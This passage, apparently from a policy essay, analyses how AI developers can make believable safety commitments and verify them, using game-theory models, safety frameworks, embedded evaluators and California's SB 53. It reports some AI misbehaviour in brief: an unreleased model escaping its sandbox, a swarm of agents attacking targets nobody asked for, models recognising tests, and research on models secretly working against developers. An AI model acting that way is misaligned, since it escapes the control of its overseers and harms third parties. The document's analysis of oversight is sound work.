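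If a promise is written into a contract, a court can award damages when someone breaks it. This works well for payments and supplies, where both sides can define a breach in advance. It is much harder to define a breach of a promise to "develop carefully", and an agreement among competitors to slow down may itself break competition law.

Another option is to change who controls the company. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI presented a cap on shareholders' returns and control by a nonprofit as protection against the temptation to release something catastrophic for profit. OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025. The nonprofit kept control, but according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from a year later, nine of its eleven directors also sit on the board of the company they oversee. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino,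 2026) reports that the company eventually dropped the word "safely" from the statement. A company's structure is a weak commitment if the people it restrains can rewrite it. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the attorney general of California should be harder to escape, because the company can't amend it alone.

Law does the most to make a promise believable, since it binds rivals too. In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed that outside testers examine every model above a certain amount of computing power, and that the government be able to block any model that failed. The tests would cover four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. In November he added that obeying such a law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it carelessly causes. The drawback, Amodei warns, is that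 Congress can take several years to act, and AI changes completely in that time.

Finally, a company can make a promise more believable by doing something it can't easily undo. A developer that sold a third of its chips, for example, would be slower until it replaced them. A developer that pauses for a month loses that month for good, which is evidence of what it is willing to sacrifice, but the pause doesn't bind it to anything because it can return to full speed afterwards.

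### Going first, or only together

Even a completely believable promise can be a mistake. If one developer in the prisoner's dilemma makes a deposit of 3 on its own, its rival knows that it will cooperate and can earn 5 by defecting, which leaves the first developer with 0. The developer does better with a conditional pledge, in which the deposit counts only if the rival makes the same one. If both sign, they get 3 each, and if the rival refuses, they get 1 each, as they would have without the offer.

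In a stag hunt, a unilateral promise is enough to secure cooperation, because a rival who is certain of the other's cooperation does best by cooperating too. In chicken, the same promise is harmful, because the rival then knows it can defect safely. The developers disagree about which game they are in, so they also disagree about whether anyone should go first.

The weakness of a conditional pledge is that a company can set a condition it never expects the others to meet. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) described how AI was taking over more of its own development. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic supported a pause, but only if several well-funded developers near the frontier, in more than one country, stopped on the same terms. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa did not think this was a genuine call to slow down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI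 could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. The condition is reasonable for a company in a prisoner's dilemma, but a company that wanted to keep racing could make the same pledge without giving anything up, so rivals can learn very little from it.

### A contract that pays people to sign

An assurance contract is a conditional pledge that parties can sign. Each agrees to contribute if enough others do, and owes nothing if they don't. The economist Alexander Tabarrok improved on this idea in *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts* (1998).

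Suppose a safety project is worth 30 to each of five firms. An organiser asks each firm to sign a contract to pay 20. If all five sign, the project goes ahead. If any firm refuses, the project fails, nobody pays the 20, and the organiser gives 2 to each firm that signed.

| | The other four sign | At least one other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **The firm signs** | 30 − 20 = 10 | 2 |
| **The firm refuses** | 0 | 0 |

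Signing is best in both columns, so a firm doesn't need to guess what the others will do. Without the payment of 2, a firm that expected someone else to refuse would get 0 either way and might not sign, and if all five thought like this, the project would fail. If the organiser offers the payment, all five sign, so it never has to pay. If the project costs 90, the organiser keeps 10 of the 100 it collects. The most it can lose is 8, if four firms sign and one refuses.

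The example assumes that the organiser knows what the project is worth to each firm. If it is worth only 15 to one of them, that firm would lose 5 by completing the deal, so it refuses and the project fails, although it would have been worth 135 in total. The organiser could let the project go ahead with four signatures, but that brings back free-riding, because a firm that expected the other four to sign would get 30 by refusing and only 10 by signing. If all five must sign, each has a veto, which it could use to demand better terms from the rest.

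AI developers would have to promise restraint as well as money. A court can collect 20 from a firm that signed, but a developer that signs an agreement to slow down can still speed up in secret. In the example, a firm that refuses gets 0, but a developer may profit when an agreement fails, for instance because it expects to win the race. An organiser would then have to pay the developer more for signing than the developer expects to gain from the failure, and is unlikely to have that much money.

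### Voluntary pledges or a rule for everyone

Governments could punish every developer that cuts corners on safety instead of relying on pledges. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) compares the two approaches in a model of a short race. Two developers each work either safely or unsafely throughout. Safe work costs *c* per round and advances a developer by one step, while unsafe work costs nothing and advances it by *s* steps. The two share a market worth *b* per round in proportion to their speed, and the first to complete *W* steps wins a prize *B*, which they split if they tie. An unsafe developer escapes disaster with probability *p*, and otherwise loses everything it earned.

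The table gives a developer's average payoff per round with the paper's main values: *b* = 4, *c* = 1, *s* = 1.5, *B* = 10,000 and *W* = 100. The market shares and safety costs match those in Domingos and Han's online race experiment.

| Developer and rival | Formula | 10% risk of disaster | 50% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | *B*/2*W* + *b*/2 − *c* | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| Safe against unsafe | *b*/(*s* + 1) − *c* | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
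| Unsafe against safe | *p*(*sB*/*W* + *sb*/(*s* + 1)) | 137.2 | 76.2 | 15.2 |
| Both unsafe | *p*(*sB*/2*W* + *b*/2) | 69.3 | 38.5 | 7.7 |

When the risk is below 1 − 1/*s*, or about 33%, both developers earn more if both work unsafely. When it is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or about 78%, developers that copy whoever does best end up working safely. Between these thresholds, they end up working unsafely, although they would all earn more by working safely. Only this middle range needs intervention, but a regulator may not know how high the risk is until the technology is well advanced. A regulator that punishes all unsafe work also suppresses risk-taking that would have benefited both developers.

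In a model by Han and colleagues, developers can offer a commitment to work safely before the race begins. The commitment takes effect only if both developers agree. Developers that sign and then work unsafely face a penalty, but those that refuse to sign do not. When the other side refuses, developers that were willing to sign mostly work unsafely.

In the table, two developers that sign and comply at a 50% risk get 51 each, while two without a commitment get 38.5. A developer loses nothing by offering to sign if the other refuses, and gains 12.5 if the other accepts, so offering is worthwhile if making the commitment reduces its payoff by less than that amount. At a 10% risk, each would get 51 with the commitment and 69.3 without it, so neither signs. Because developers sign only when it benefits them, the regulator doesn't have to estimate the risk.

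The penalty also has to be large enough to make cheating unattractive. At a 50% risk, a developer that signs and then cheats would earn 76.2 without a penalty, so the penalty must take away at least a third of that. At a 34% risk, it must take away about half. The penalty in the paper slows the cheater down, from 1.5 steps a round to 0.5 in the main examples. A victim that has to impose the penalty itself also slows down, by 0.3 steps in one example and by a full step in another, which would bring it to a halt. Some developers would therefore sign and behave well but leave the punishing to others, another form of free-riding. An outside institution such as the European Union could punish cheaters without this problem. Han and colleagues conclude that commitments backed by either kind of penalty lead to good outcomes at every level of risk, and that in the middle range they produce more safety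 than punishment alone.

The model includes only developers, so "good" here means good for them, and a 10% chance of disaster is acceptable if the prize is large enough. When most of the harm would fall on outsiders, developers may decline to sign at levels of risk where the public would want a rule, and compulsory regulation is then the better choice. The model also matches developers in pairs, so a refusal affects only one pair. In an industry where all developers compete with one another, a single refusal could lead all the others to race.

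### Promises with a clause about rivals

The best-known conditional promise in AI is in OpenAI's 2018 charter. OpenAI worried that the late stages of AGI development could become a race with no time for adequate safety precautions, so it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would work out the details case by case, but gave the example of a project that was more likely than not to succeed within two years.

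If rivals believed this promise, they would feel less pressure to race, because a careful leader would get OpenAI's help instead of having to outrun it. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival shares its values, takes enough care and is close enough to success. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that one or two more years of progress at the same rate would probably produce what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Anthropic could have argued that it nearly met OpenAI's conditions, but OpenAI could have disputed whether it met any of them.

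According to Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, the principles that OpenAI published in April 2026 do not mention stepping aside. Instead, OpenAI expects that it may have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. The charter stayed on its website, but the policy agenda that OpenAI (2026) published in June names the five new principles as the company's guide. A rival would therefore be unwise to count on the charter's clause about stepping aside.

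Developers' safety frameworks, which set out what capabilities would make a model dangerous and what safeguards the company would then apply, also contain clauses about rivals. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the risk. OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. To use it, OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and remain more protective than the other developer. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

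Relaxing safeguards because a rival's are weaker makes sense for some kinds of misuse. If a competitor's model already gives people instructions for a biological weapon, refusing to give the same instructions protects few people. The case is much weaker for loss of control, because each developer's models can escape separately, so a second careless company adds to the danger. Clauses that allow developers to relax their safeguards in this way can also lower standards in steps. If three developers have safeguards of strength 10, 6 and 4, and each may drop to one point above a less careful rival, the second can go from 6 to 5, which allows the first to go from 10 to 6. OpenAI's requirement to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's slows the decline but doesn't prevent it.

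In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training if its safeguards were not ready for a more capable model. The new version of its policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic now commits to delaying development for safety mainly when it believes it has a significant lead. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were pressing ahead.

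Tying restraint to a lead makes some sense, because a leader gives up less by waiting and, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, is the only source of danger. But Anthropic judges the size of its own lead. Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the company could nearly always say that its lead was too small.

Sixteen companies made up to eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, such as testing models before release and protecting their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting weights, the average was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. A zero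 means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company may have kept its promise without disclosing it. But if outsiders can't tell whether a company kept its promise, breaking it won't hurt the company's reputation. None of these commitments required a company to slow down, which would have been a much harder test.

### The calls of September 2026

In August 2026, Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. An Anthropic researcher then resigned, warning about the threat to humanity, and members of Congress began to demand action.

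On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of AI development. First, since about that summer, AI had been helping to build its successors, and progress had become drastically faster. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet. In 2023, he had thought a pause made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He argued that with current models, an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

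His plan had three steps, and only the first bound Anthropic.

| Step | Who has to act |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside each company, with access like an employee's | Anthropic committed itself at once and asked governments to require the same of others |
| Common safety standards and limits on the pace of AI progress in democracies | All frontier developers there, with government support for forms of coordination that are legally difficult |
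| Coordination with authoritarian states | The United States, other democracies and their adversaries |

The first step opened Anthropic to inspection, which would make a later promise about pace easier to believe, but it did not slow the company down. The proposed limit on speed was conditional, and Amodei offered no pace that Anthropic would keep if the others refused.

Berkowitz recorded the replies to the essay. Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after it appeared. Altman agreed 90 minutes later "that we need to pace the frontier". That evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

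Of the three, only Altman made a specific promise, to match the commitment on evaluators. Within days he added that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an exemption from competition law to work on safety, ABC News reported.

 

Altman also wrote that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, but insisted that pacing did not mean stopping (Constantin, *Sam Altman*, 2026). He accepted that slowing down would have downsides, but thought it worthwhile to keep people confident in American AI companies (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development*, 2026). He didn't specify a speed either.

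David Sacks tested these promises by daring the companies to slow down without the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their statements were a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. The test is a little unfair, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma could sincerely want a common rule and still refuse to slow down first.

### What the companies did next

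Anthropic has done the most that outsiders can see. In October it agreed to let METR, a nonprofit evaluator, assess its models and safety practices. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and monitoring and to fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would extend it if safety and security were not satisfactory by January.

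Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the delay is at least six weeks, which the CEO called "very substantial" in such a close race. With the baseline figures in Gan's model, falling six weeks behind two equal rivals would lower a developer's chance of winning from 33% to about 31%. When the prize is enormous, that is a real sacrifice, but not a crippling one. Investors didn't seem alarmed. Anthropic had gone public earlier in November, and its shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

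Anthropic also promised that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days, with an agency able to extend the wait. It would be expected from the race models that the wait one developer adopts voluntarily is shorter than the wait proposed for all of them.

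The 14-day promise is more precise than anything in the September statements, but Anthropic calls it an experiment and can end it at will. The company also decides which models advance the frontier and which research counts. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the promise hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that if six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point of no return, the 14-day waits would add 84 days in total. By the same arithmetic, waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months.

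Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop whatever its rivals do, because a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it. Supporters call this position SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The writer Scott Alexander has argued against it, while Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, have criticised his arguments. Amodei rejects stopping because he thinks that authoritarian states would then build powerful AI first, and that companies can build it safely. Gan's figures partly support both sides, since a single developer that nearly halted capability research would achieve about a quarter of the reduction in risk that a common rule would. The model leaves out the effect of raising awareness. If one company's decision to stop persuaded a government to act, it could reduce risk far more than the removal of one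 competitor would.

In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce), which it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that they get less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. He also notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. A company that replaces a strong promise with a weaker one in this way avoids openly breaking its word, and critics can object only if they remember the original promise.

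OpenAI has been less specific than Anthropic about the pace of AI development. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* describes Altman taking employees through three proposals the industry had discussed, and predicts that the company will struggle to get every frontier developer to agree on one.

Google and SpaceX had promised nothing specific on 12 September, so they had fewer commitments to break. Both have since accepted obligations under the Accord. On 3 December the White House said that they and four other companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). These commitments are also voluntary, but they have a deadline, and the government can embarrass a company that misses it. Amodei's third step has advanced less, although he welcomed the White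 House's move to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

None of the four companies has adopted a limit on its overall speed that a rival could check. Rivals can't check even Anthropic's 14-day wait, because they can't see which model its researchers are using. Amodei called embedding evaluators the key step for verifying any promise about pace. A developer deciding whether to match Anthropic's wait would have to rely on what those evaluators can see and are free to report.

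## Checking that others keep the bargain

Penances, fines and conditional pledges all depend on somebody noticing a breach. How hard that is depends on what the developers have promised.

| Promise | Evidence that would settle the matter | What rivals can see without help |
|---|---|---|
| Spend money or staff time on joint safety work | Accounts and work logs | Payments into a common fund, but not whether the company cut its own safety budget to make them |
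| Test models before release | Dated records of tests on the version that went on sale | A published summary, and the released model itself |
| Report incidents | Internal logs and messages | Incidents that outsiders notice |
| Limit internal capabilities | Test scores of unreleased models, and the dates when staff began using them | Almost nothing until release |
| Limit computing power for capability research | A record of what each chip was doing | Chip purchases and data centres, but not how the company uses them |

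A promise to test models is the easiest to check, because a rival can buy access to the released model and repeat the tests. Incident reports are much harder to interpret. A developer that reports no incidents may have had none or may have hidden them. A developer with good monitoring will find more incidents than a careless rival and so look more dangerous.

### How likely detection must be

Suppose a developer gains 20 by cheating and loses 100 if it gets caught. If *q* is the chance of detection, the average penalty for cheating is 100*q*, so the developer has no reason to cheat once *q* reaches one fifth. To deter cheating, the chance of detection times the penalty must exceed the gain.

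Suppose a developer gains 20 by cheating and loses 100 if caught. To deter it, the chance of detection, *q*, must be at least 20%. Deterrence depends on the penalty the developer would actually suffer. If it can lose only 40, *q* must be at least 50%, and if it can lose only 15, even certain detection won't deter it. Taking away the gain as well as imposing the full penalty lowers the required *q* slightly, to about 17%. False alarms raise it. If inspectors wrongly accuse honest developers 5% of the time, an honest developer loses 5 on average, and the required *q* rises to 25%.

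Several weak checks can replace a strong one. If each check independently has a 5% chance of exposing a breach, five checks together have just over a one in five chance. Whistleblowers, chip records and outside tests could therefore deter cheating together even if each is quite unreliable, provided no single trick defeats them all. The speed of detection also matters, because a cheater keeps benefiting until someone notices.

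Inspectors also need a reason to inspect. Suppose an inspection always exposes cheating, costs the inspector 2, and is worth 40 to the inspector if it catches a cheat. If the developer never cheated, the inspector would stop inspecting to save money, and the developer would then cheat. In equilibrium, the inspector inspects a fifth of the time and the developer cheats 5% of the time (2 divided by 40). Doubling the penalty for cheating to 200 halves the inspections but leaves cheating at 5%. The political scientist George Tsebelis made this argument about policing in *Penalty Has No Impact on Crime* (1990). The argument no longer holds if the inspector commits in advance to inspecting slightly more than a fifth of the time, because honesty is then always the developer's best choice. This favours stationing inspectors permanently at companies over inspecting only when someone is suspicious.

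### Evidence that helps competitors

The best proof that a developer is keeping to an agreed pace would be a full record of its research, but that is also the information its rivals would most like to have. This creates a disclosure dilemma, in which evidence that reassures rivals may also help them catch up. Similarly, a frank account of an accident may help somebody sue the developer. Disclosure can also make a leader less careful by revealing how close its rivals are, as the race models showed.

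The dilemma would mostly disappear if companies could prove, without any drawback, that they were keeping the agreement. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that in that situation sellers with good products disclose their quality, so buyers assume the worst of any seller that keeps silent. But when proof reveals trade secrets, honest companies also have a reason to keep silent, and their rivals can't tell them apart from cheats.

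An outside evaluator can reduce what a developer loses by letting others check that it is keeping an agreement. Suppose the agreement is worth 10 to the developer, but it would lose 15 by opening its records to rivals. It won't open them, even if the agreement then collapses. If an evaluator reads the records and publishes only a verdict, the developer may lose just 2. Accepting that loss is worthwhile if the verdict raises the agreement's chance of survival by more than 20 percentage points. The size of the increase depends on whether rivals believe the evaluator.

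Aviation handles the liability problem similarly. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential NASA system. NASA removes their names, and the aviation regulator waives penalties for most unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. AI companies would need comparable protection for incident reports, but it shouldn't cover harm they caused through carelessness.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

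The most thorough attempt so far to measure a developer's pace from the inside began in August 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who worked at Anthropic until 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic could decline individual requests. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

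Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has clear instructions and a result that software can grade. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, and it confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

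| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Main analysis of Anthropic's benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |

These ranges would be a problem for any agreement that limited the speed of improvement. If developers had agreed to improve no faster than 1.5 times the old rate, METR's judgement would suggest a breach, but a developer could cite several figures in the table to deny it.

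Outsiders can't settle such a dispute because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of progress in algorithms and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them.

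Anthropic's reason is plausible, since describing what sped up its research could help others speed up theirs. That is a good reason not to publish the evidence, but a weaker reason to withhold it from a government or legislature that can keep a secret. On 4 December Anthropic declined to give the unredacted report to a committee of the British House of Commons. The committee's chair replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy within a week (Byrne, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

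Even with these limits, METR found a discrepancy that outsiders would have missed. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, the company's central estimate was just below 2, and it thought a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but a company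 that judges itself against a threshold has an interest in which side of it a number falls.

Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion about this. It was the check most relevant to a limit on capability research like the common rule in Gan's model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* has since proposed that developers publish figures on how they allocate compute, how much of their research AI performs and how well people oversee AI agents. The company published its own figures for all three and plans to have outside evaluators monitor them.

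In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) explain how such figures could be checked. Each company would log every job that runs on its chips, including the chip hours, user, model and data, and publish the share that goes to capability research. In their illustration, that share is 66% without a slowdown and 20% with one. They argue that simple logging would fail against a company with a strong motive to cheat, which could, for example, mislabel research. Stricter auditing, they argue, could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a company with a 20% limit could use 26% unnoticed, which is tolerable. Under the 7.7% limit in Gan's twelve-month rule, the same error would let it use almost twice the agreed share.

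### Evaluators with company laptops

Outside evaluators used to see a model mainly in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing at that stage comes too late and covers too little. A model can do serious damage while only the company's staff are using it. Much of the risk depends on the company's own monitoring, which a test of the model can't reveal. And models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Apollo, a company and former nonprofit that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, notes that final testing could not have caught the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

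In September, Amodei promised employee-like access, a quick change from Anthropic's earlier terms. For its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview. METR also had ten working days to run its own tests, and Anthropic could edit its summary. Anthropic could also veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although it made no redactions.

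In mid-October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and a workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the company can no longer veto their conclusions but can still require redactions. METR had done most of its work on the November assessment before this access began, so later assessments will be a better test of the arrangement.

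OpenAI's programme is narrower. Apollo has six people there for four months, investigating whether models could secretly work against their developer. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Apollo may disclose any refusal to confirm. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. METR sets its own priorities within that run but can't choose to examine a different one.

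METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in early 2026 in which Google and Meta joined Anthropic and OpenAI in giving METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. Apollo Research warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such arrangements may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings.

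An evaluator that works inside several companies could tell each one whether the others are keeping an agreement without revealing how their models work. METR comes closest to this. It would have to be extremely discreet, since a single leak could end its access everywhere. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes its precautions, including six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they use code names.

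Whether this would satisfy rivals depends on how much they distrust each other. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of assurance that runs from short audits to continuous checks that can withstand deliberate deception. Because an agreement on pace would give companies a strong reason to deceive the evaluator, it would need assurance near the top of that scale, which no existing arrangement comes close to providing.

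### When rivals test each other

Competitors can also check each other. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results in August. Each relaxed some of its safeguards so that the other could test the underlying model. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

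OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following their developer's instructions over a user's, but less resistant than o3 and o4-mini to some attempts to talk them out of their rules. The Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time on questions designed to make models invent facts, while OpenAI's reasoning models declined less often but made more errors. Anthropic found that o3 behaved at least as well as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with requests such as planning an attack.

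Both companies published unflattering results about themselves and compliments to a rival, which makes the findings more credible. A rival has the expertise to find faults and, unlike an auditor that depends on its client, a reason to look hard, but it may also exaggerate what it finds. If the exercise becomes routine, each company may instead go easy on the other in the hope of the same treatment.

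Earlier that August, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, which forbid customers to use the model to build competing products. Anthropic said it would keep access open for safety tests. Safety testing is hard to separate from competitive use, because a company that tests a rival's model thoroughly also learns what the model does well. The exercise covered only released models, so it would not have revealed whether a company had broken a limit on internal development.

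### Auditors who depend on the audited

A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace one that reports bad news. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where many industrial plants had to commission yearly pollution audits (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a reformed scheme for two years and left the other 240 under the old rules.

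Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air. The researchers had independent engineers take the same measurements, and they found that the true figure was 59%. Many of the auditors' false readings were just below the limit.

The reformed scheme made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules were more truthful under the new ones, so the improvement came from their incentives rather than from better auditors. Plants in the scheme also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters, which were most at risk of action by the regulator.

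The scheme changed four things, and AI evaluations have adopted at most part of one.

| Change in Gujarat | Evaluations at Anthropic and OpenAI by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random | Each company chooses its evaluators |
| A central fund paid auditors a fixed fee | Donors fund METR, which takes no fee but accepts free use of models |
| Engineers repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings | No second team repeats the work |
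| In the second year, accurate auditors earned more | Nobody pays for accuracy |

The trial introduced the changes together, so nobody can tell how much each would achieve alone. That is a reason for caution about how much METR's refusal of fees achieves, since an evaluator can depend on a company in other ways. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four evaluators, for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down.

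In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. It also names the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Accenture has sold services based on Claude since the two companies announced a partnership in December 2025, so its independence is open to question.

Randomly assigning auditors would be harder in AI than in Gujarat, because few organisations are qualified and each new one that enters a company could leak its secrets. Repeating a sample of the work looks more practical. A second team that rechecked one finding in five, chosen at random, would need access to only a fraction of the evidence, and the first team would not know in advance which findings would be rechecked. But an honest audit changes a company's behaviour only if someone acts on it, as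 the regulator in Gujarat could by shutting a plant down.

### California's attempt to verify

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, gives the state part of the job of checking on developers. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must also send that office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The reports are exempt from public records requests, which eases the disclosure dilemma, and the law protects employees who report dangers.

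*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a policy of "trust but verify", and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines how it could work in practice. Under this policy, companies design their own precautions, because they know most about their own systems, and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. How well this works depends largely on details California has yet to settle, including how specific a company's framework has to be. A company that promises only "appropriate" testing can hardly break that promise, so the prospect of a fine gives companies a reason to write vaguely.

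Singer and colleagues conclude in their report that California needs more capacity for outside evaluation, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to AI that automates its own development. The supply of experts is limited. Since working on the report, one member of the writing group has joined Anthropic, another has joined the state's emergency office, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

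The policy's verification requirements are also weaker than legislators first intended. According to a California Assembly analysis from July 2025, SB 53 would have required developers to undergo a yearly outside audit of whether they followed their own safety rules. The requirement would have begun in 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow, but the legislature removed it before passing the bill. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without strong outside verification, the state may enforce the law only in egregious cases.

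The penalty is also small. The law caps fines at $1 million per violation, so a developer that gained $5 million from one violation would profit even if the state were certain to catch it. Lawsuits and lost customers could raise the total cost well above the fine, but only if the violation became public.

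## Who joins, who stays out and how the gains are divided

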